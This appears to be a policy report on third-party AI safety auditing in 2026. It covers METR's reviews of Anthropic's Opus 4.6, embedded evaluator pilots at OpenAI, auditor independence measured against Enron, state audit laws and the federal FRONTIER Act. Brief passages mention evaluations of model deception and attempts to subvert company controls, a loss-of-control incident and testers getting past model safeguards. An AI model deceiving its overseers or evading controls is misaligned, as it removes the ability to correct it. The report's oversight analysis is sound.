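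The second review concerned the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none thought it could. But five had first given other answers, and Anthropic had followed up with only those five to clarify. Four then changed their answers, and the fifth never directly answered the question. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting that missing answer as a no, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

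Another flaw in the survey was that its lowest answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at zero would have given the same answer. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the months that Opus 4.6 had been on sale without credible reports of it automating dangerous research. That was sensible, but an auditor assessing an unreleased model will have no such track record.

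For METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also gave METR non-public access to a version without some of the usual restrictions and to the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier developers committed in September to giving outside evaluators much deeper, employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of partners but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's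 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to subvert the company's controls.

| | METR on sabotage | METR on automated research | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Confidential supplement, including the survey questions and summaries of the follow-ups | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, as OpenAI announced it |
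| Time | Three weeks | Seven weeks | Six people for four months |
| Conclusion | Risk very low, some arguments weak | Risk very low, evidence inadequate | None yet |
| Publication | Anthropic could redact or veto, and METR reworded one minor point | Anthropic could redact or veto, and made no redactions | Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about the project within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give, and that discussions were continuing. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*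 (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale, a nonprofit safety group, thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

OpenAI may still widen the access, but it had announced only that it would share "selected" models and training checkpoints, so it could decide how many. As announced, the project looked like a level 2 audit of one subject. If Meinke's description is right, the project would be too narrow to support a conclusion about OpenAI's models in general. The public learned of the disagreement before Apollo had published any findings, which is a good argument for letting auditors speak openly about their access.

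### Who pays, who chooses and who changes sides

A company needs the right to remove secrets from an auditor's report, but a right to veto the whole report would let it suppress bad news. Anthropic held both rights over METR's spring reviews. It made little use of them, and it let METR announce that the reviews were under way, so outsiders would have noticed if one was never published. METR wants future agreements to allow only redaction. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that both companies sought control over what evaluators published. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI said its cuts protected confidential information.

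Payment is a less visible form of influence. In its first 2026 review, METR does not state who paid for the work. It has traditionally relied on donations rather than fees from AI companies, though the companies have given it free use of their models. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) reports that as auditing grows into an industry, more of its funding is coming from the companies under review. An auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may still hope to win the next contract. Unpaid evaluators face similar pressure, as METR acknowledged after investigating the Hugging Face attack.

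Other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. AI auditors would find this limit hard to meet because the industry has so few large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six of them have pledged to hire an outside auditor by 31 December. If one firm worked only for these six, for equal fees, each would provide about 17% of its income. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client. They also call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the companies they audit.

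Economists including Esther Duflo tested one such method in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. They assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The team changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Rechecking a smoke reading is also much easier than rechecking a judgement about a model's intentions. Still, the result suggests that auditors respond strongly to who hires them and who checks their work.

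A company that selects its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Standard contracts would help, because a company could not favour whichever firm asked for the least access. It would also help if companies had to announce publicly when they change auditors. A listed American company must announce a change of financial auditor within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over the accounts. An AI company that stops working with a safety evaluator usually has no such duty.

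Staff who move between auditors and AI companies create a different conflict of interest. An auditor may go easy on a former colleague or a future employer, and many AI experts own shares in the companies they know best. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods in both directions and would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit. As an exception, recent employees with rare skills could advise on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit. This is a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, but each exception should be disclosed publicly, because the answer to a narrow technical question may decide the outcome of the whole audit.

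### What financial auditing learned from Enron

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance and could gain business from stricter standards, but the history of financial auditing suggests her question is a good one.

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit could have cost it far more than the audit fee. Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen employee.

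Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which addressed each of these conflicts. Auditors can no longer sell many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, chooses the auditor and sets the fee. The partner who leads the audit must be replaced after five years. A firm cannot audit a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so it does not depend on money from the auditors it inspects.

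These changes probably helped. Serious corrections to published accounts became much rarer in the decade after the mid-2000s, although companies also improved their own controls then, partly because the same Act required it. But the board's inspectors still find many poor audits. They concluded that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The inspectors choose many audits because they are riskier, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

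The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board that oversees auditors, and some of its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. This let KPMG tidy up those files before the inspections. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating by its staff on training exams. An AI auditor that knew which of its audits an overseer would check could also tidy up those files in advance.

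Auditors promise much less than a guarantee that there is no fraud, but many people believe a clean audit provides one. The German payments company Wirecard received clean audits from EY for years before it admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. AI audits could easily create the same misunderstanding. A level 1 auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack, and the company might then advertise the model as "independently audited".

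Brundage and colleagues want a similar overseer for AI auditors, which would probably need government backing. Companies could copy another of the reforms without waiting for a law, by letting people outside management choose the auditor. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used that power for the August report, and thinks it should for the next one.

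## Mandatory audits and government testing

No American law yet requires AI companies to undergo an outside audit. Illinois will be the first state to require one, starting in January 2028. The state Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

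### What Illinois requires

Most of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's SB 53. It applies to the same large developers.

Under a new requirement, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. Those rules, like California's, forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to consider whether the company is telling the truth as well as whether it has published the required documents. The audit need not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section of the Act.

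The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or direct access to models, so an auditor who wants either may have to negotiate for it.

The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls, explain the methods and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials get the same redacted copy. If they ask for the full report, the company may still redact trade secrets and security details. The attorney general might obtain the redacted material in an investigation, but would need a reason to start one.

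The Illinois General Assembly set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can sue. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first published report may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

Illinois auditors will check compliance, not whether the company's precautions are good enough. A company that promised only to consider safeguards could therefore pass its audit without adopting any.

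The rules on independence are also fairly limited. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the company chooses the auditor, can keep the same one indefinitely, and is not clearly barred from buying consulting from it. Congress tried to fix all three problems in financial auditing after Enron. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the profession has not yet agreed on any for frontier AI.

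### Building a supply of auditors

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

The first, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations, private bodies that audit AI developers under a public licence or standard. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating these organisations. It must consider their technical expertise, their methods and their independence from the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending a body that, for example, misrepresents its work or has poor cybersecurity. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

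Companies have one modest legal reason to have their AI systems audited under the new standards. If someone sues over harm from a system, the fact that it was audited is relevant to the case but does not decide it. The company could use the audit to show that it took precautions, but the victim could still argue that they were inadequate.

The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits it covers. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the law barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final version bars an auditor only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and start negotiating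 for a job with the company the next day.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state should license verification organisations, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois and California bills. Legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

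Illinois requires companies to start hiring auditors on the day of California's deadline for publishing its criteria, and a year before California must open its registry. Illinois does not require auditors to hold a licence from any state. The first auditors will therefore largely set their own standards, and regulators may later find it awkward to reject methods that companies have already paid for.

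### The June draft and the July bill

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They wanted comments on it before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and suspended state laws on AI development for three years.

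Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a separate and much shorter bill, on 23 July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026) describes it as drawn from the June draft in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill covers only frontier models, and it overrides state law on only three subjects but with no end date.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. A company enters a higher tier only if it passes both of the tier's financial thresholds, and it keeps the duties of the tiers below.

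| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | A report with each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | A safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, and regular summaries of internal-use risks |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, with a report at least every six months |

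The spending test covers developers that the state laws miss. A laboratory with $100 million in sales and $2 billion in research spending over three years would not be subject to the Illinois audit, but it would count as large under the federal bill. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

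Large companies would face an audit described in nearly the same words as the one in Illinois, though the bill adds a right of access to staff and systems. The assessment for very large companies goes further, because the verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate as well as whether it followed its own framework.

### How the licensed verifiers would work

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences. A verifier would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not hold back bad news. The verifier would also have to describe any material limits on its access, which would at least document a dispute like the one between Apollo and OpenAI.

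The company would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether that response was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would publish a redacted version. If the Under Secretary or an attorney general thought the redactions went too far, the Under Secretary would review them. If a verifier decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have a week to report the change.

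Under the bill, a company could be fined for refusing access or filing a misleading response, but not directly for rejecting a verifier's recommendations. Later regulations might make some corrections compulsory. Without such regulations, a company could publish a verifier's critical assessment without making the recommended changes.

The standard for acceptable risk is also permissive. Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a company expects $300 billion in benefits from a model that has a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would reduce the expected loss by $50 billion, but the standard would not require it because the benefits already exceed the risk. The standard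 also allows benefits to customers to offset danger to people who never use the model.

Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. There is a good argument for some protection, since few firms would accept a contract that could bankrupt them. But fear of lawsuits helps keep financial auditors careful, and the bill relies mostly on the threat of losing a licence instead. AI companies would still choose their own verifiers, so a lenient verifier could attract more business until the government noticed.

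If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the first assessments could realistically take place in mid-2028. The Commerce Department would have until the end of June 2027 to write the licensing rules. Very large companies would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

### The Commerce Secretary's emergency power

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, internal use, or public release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

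The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. The company could demand a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on fresh findings. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which is a more serious deterrent for a company of Anthropic's size.

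Developers have some grounds to worry about this power. The Secretary is a political appointee, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one replaced it. Six weeks is long enough for a rival to release a better model. The bill does require the Secretary to state the basis for an order and prove the case at a hearing.

The public would learn about some orders late. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but would only have to send provisional orders to congressional committees, within three days. If the company fixed the problem before the provisional order lapsed, the Secretary would not always have to tell the public that the model had been dangerous.

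The emergency power would not cover a risk that was serious but not yet imminent. In some of those cases, a court could still block a model's release, because the bill requires large companies to comply with their own frameworks and lets the attorney general seek an injunction. This would work only if the company's framework had firmly committed it to withholding such a model.

### What would happen to state law

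The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. These three areas are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill covers existing laws. A state could argue that the duties it already imposes are not new. A company could reply that the bill forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them, and that the bill's sponsors want uniform national rules. The company's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the sponsors could easily have made it explicit.

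States would keep their general laws, their rules protecting children and their power over their own use of AI. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack could probably continue because it relies on general laws. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive federal reports and sue under the federal Act, but not while the federal government was suing the same company over the same violation.

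The bill would block one of Newsom's proposals for a stronger law, the expansion of incident reporting. It might still allow another, baseline safety standards, because requiring companies to build safer models does not require them to disclose, audit or report anything.

If the federal bill replaced the state laws, at least one rule would become stricter. In California and Illinois, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The federal bill drops that condition, so under it OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours.

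### Support, objections and status

OpenAI supports parts of the federal approach, including national rules that would replace state rules. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has also welcomed the similarity of the state laws as a route to a de facto national standard that it calls "reverse federalism". The two positions are compatible because either outcome would give the company one set of rules.

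Most of the recorded objections concern the June draft. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill addresses some of these objections by leaving consumer protection and child safety to the states. But it is worse than the draft for those who want states to be free to set stricter rules for frontier models, because it removes the three-year limit on preemption.

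State politicians have their own reasons to object to a federal law that replaces state ones. McNerney justified SB 813 by arguing that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. A state that gave up its own law would depend on the Commerce Department, which might enforce the federal law weakly, though the state's attorney general could still bring some cases.

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

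### Government testing before release

Government scientists already examine some models before the public can use them. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. The U.S. Commerce Department soon set up its own institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

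The two institutes published their first joint test that November, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the American testers got past its built-in safeguards in most of their attempts. The testing gave Anthropic useful information before it released the model, but the results came out four weeks after the model went on sale, so until then customers had to decide whether to use it without seeing them.

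Neither institute can demand a model or stop its release. The company decides whether to take part, when to hand over the model and which version to provide. The institutes still have some influence, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened safeguards after government testers got past them. But the public often learns about the tests from the company's system card, where the company decides how prominently to report a bad result, as Anthropic did with the British findings on Mythos 5.

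A June 2026 executive order provided for voluntary federal reviews of new models. An executive order can tell federal agencies to offer these reviews, but it cannot by itself create a general duty for private companies to submit to them. Six companies' pledge to hire outside auditors is also voluntary, and no law penalises them for breaking it.

Federal officials went further in 2026 by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to limit access to new models. These were requests rather than orders under a licensing law, but a company may find it hard to refuse a government that is also a large customer, controls exports and can open investigations. Some pressure may be justified if officials have evidence of a serious danger, but nothing requires the government to publish the request, the evidence or the company's answer. When a company restricts a model to selected customers, outsiders often cannot tell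 how much its own judgement, the government's wishes and its commercial interests each influenced the decision.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other attempt. It is unclear whether an informal request would count as an attempt, and a company that wanted to stay on good terms with the government might comply without going to court. If the rule worked, though, officials would have to put their reasons in writing and tell Congress.

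### Who can look, publish and stop a release

The regimes differ most in what an outsider can do after finding a problem.

| Regime | Who can look | Who publishes | Who can stop a release | What the founders still decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York disclosure laws | Officials, mostly at what companies file | The company | Nobody | The framework, the tests and the release |
| Illinois, from 2028 | An auditor the company hires | The company, with redactions | Nobody | The same, plus the choice of auditor |
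| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Auditors, licensed verifiers and federal officials | The company, with redactions open to review | The Commerce Secretary in an emergency, or a court enforcing the Act | The choice of verifier, and whether to follow most recommendations |
| US and UK government testing | Testers the company invites | The company and the institutes | Nobody | Whether to take part, when, and with which version |
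| EU AI Act | The AI Office | Mostly the company, in summary | The European Commission | The first proposal for what risk is acceptable, and the release unless the Commission intervenes |

Founders who control a company's board can still make most of the important decisions under any of the American rules now in force. Illinois's rules will help outsiders see whether a company keeps its promises, but the company will still decide what to promise. The European Commission already has the strongest formal power, because it can order a company to withdraw a model without waiting for an emergency.

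The FRONTIER Act would require the founders of a very large company to respond to a verifier who found their precautions inadequate. They would send the response to the verifier and a fuller report to the Commerce Department, but the bill does not require them to publish either.
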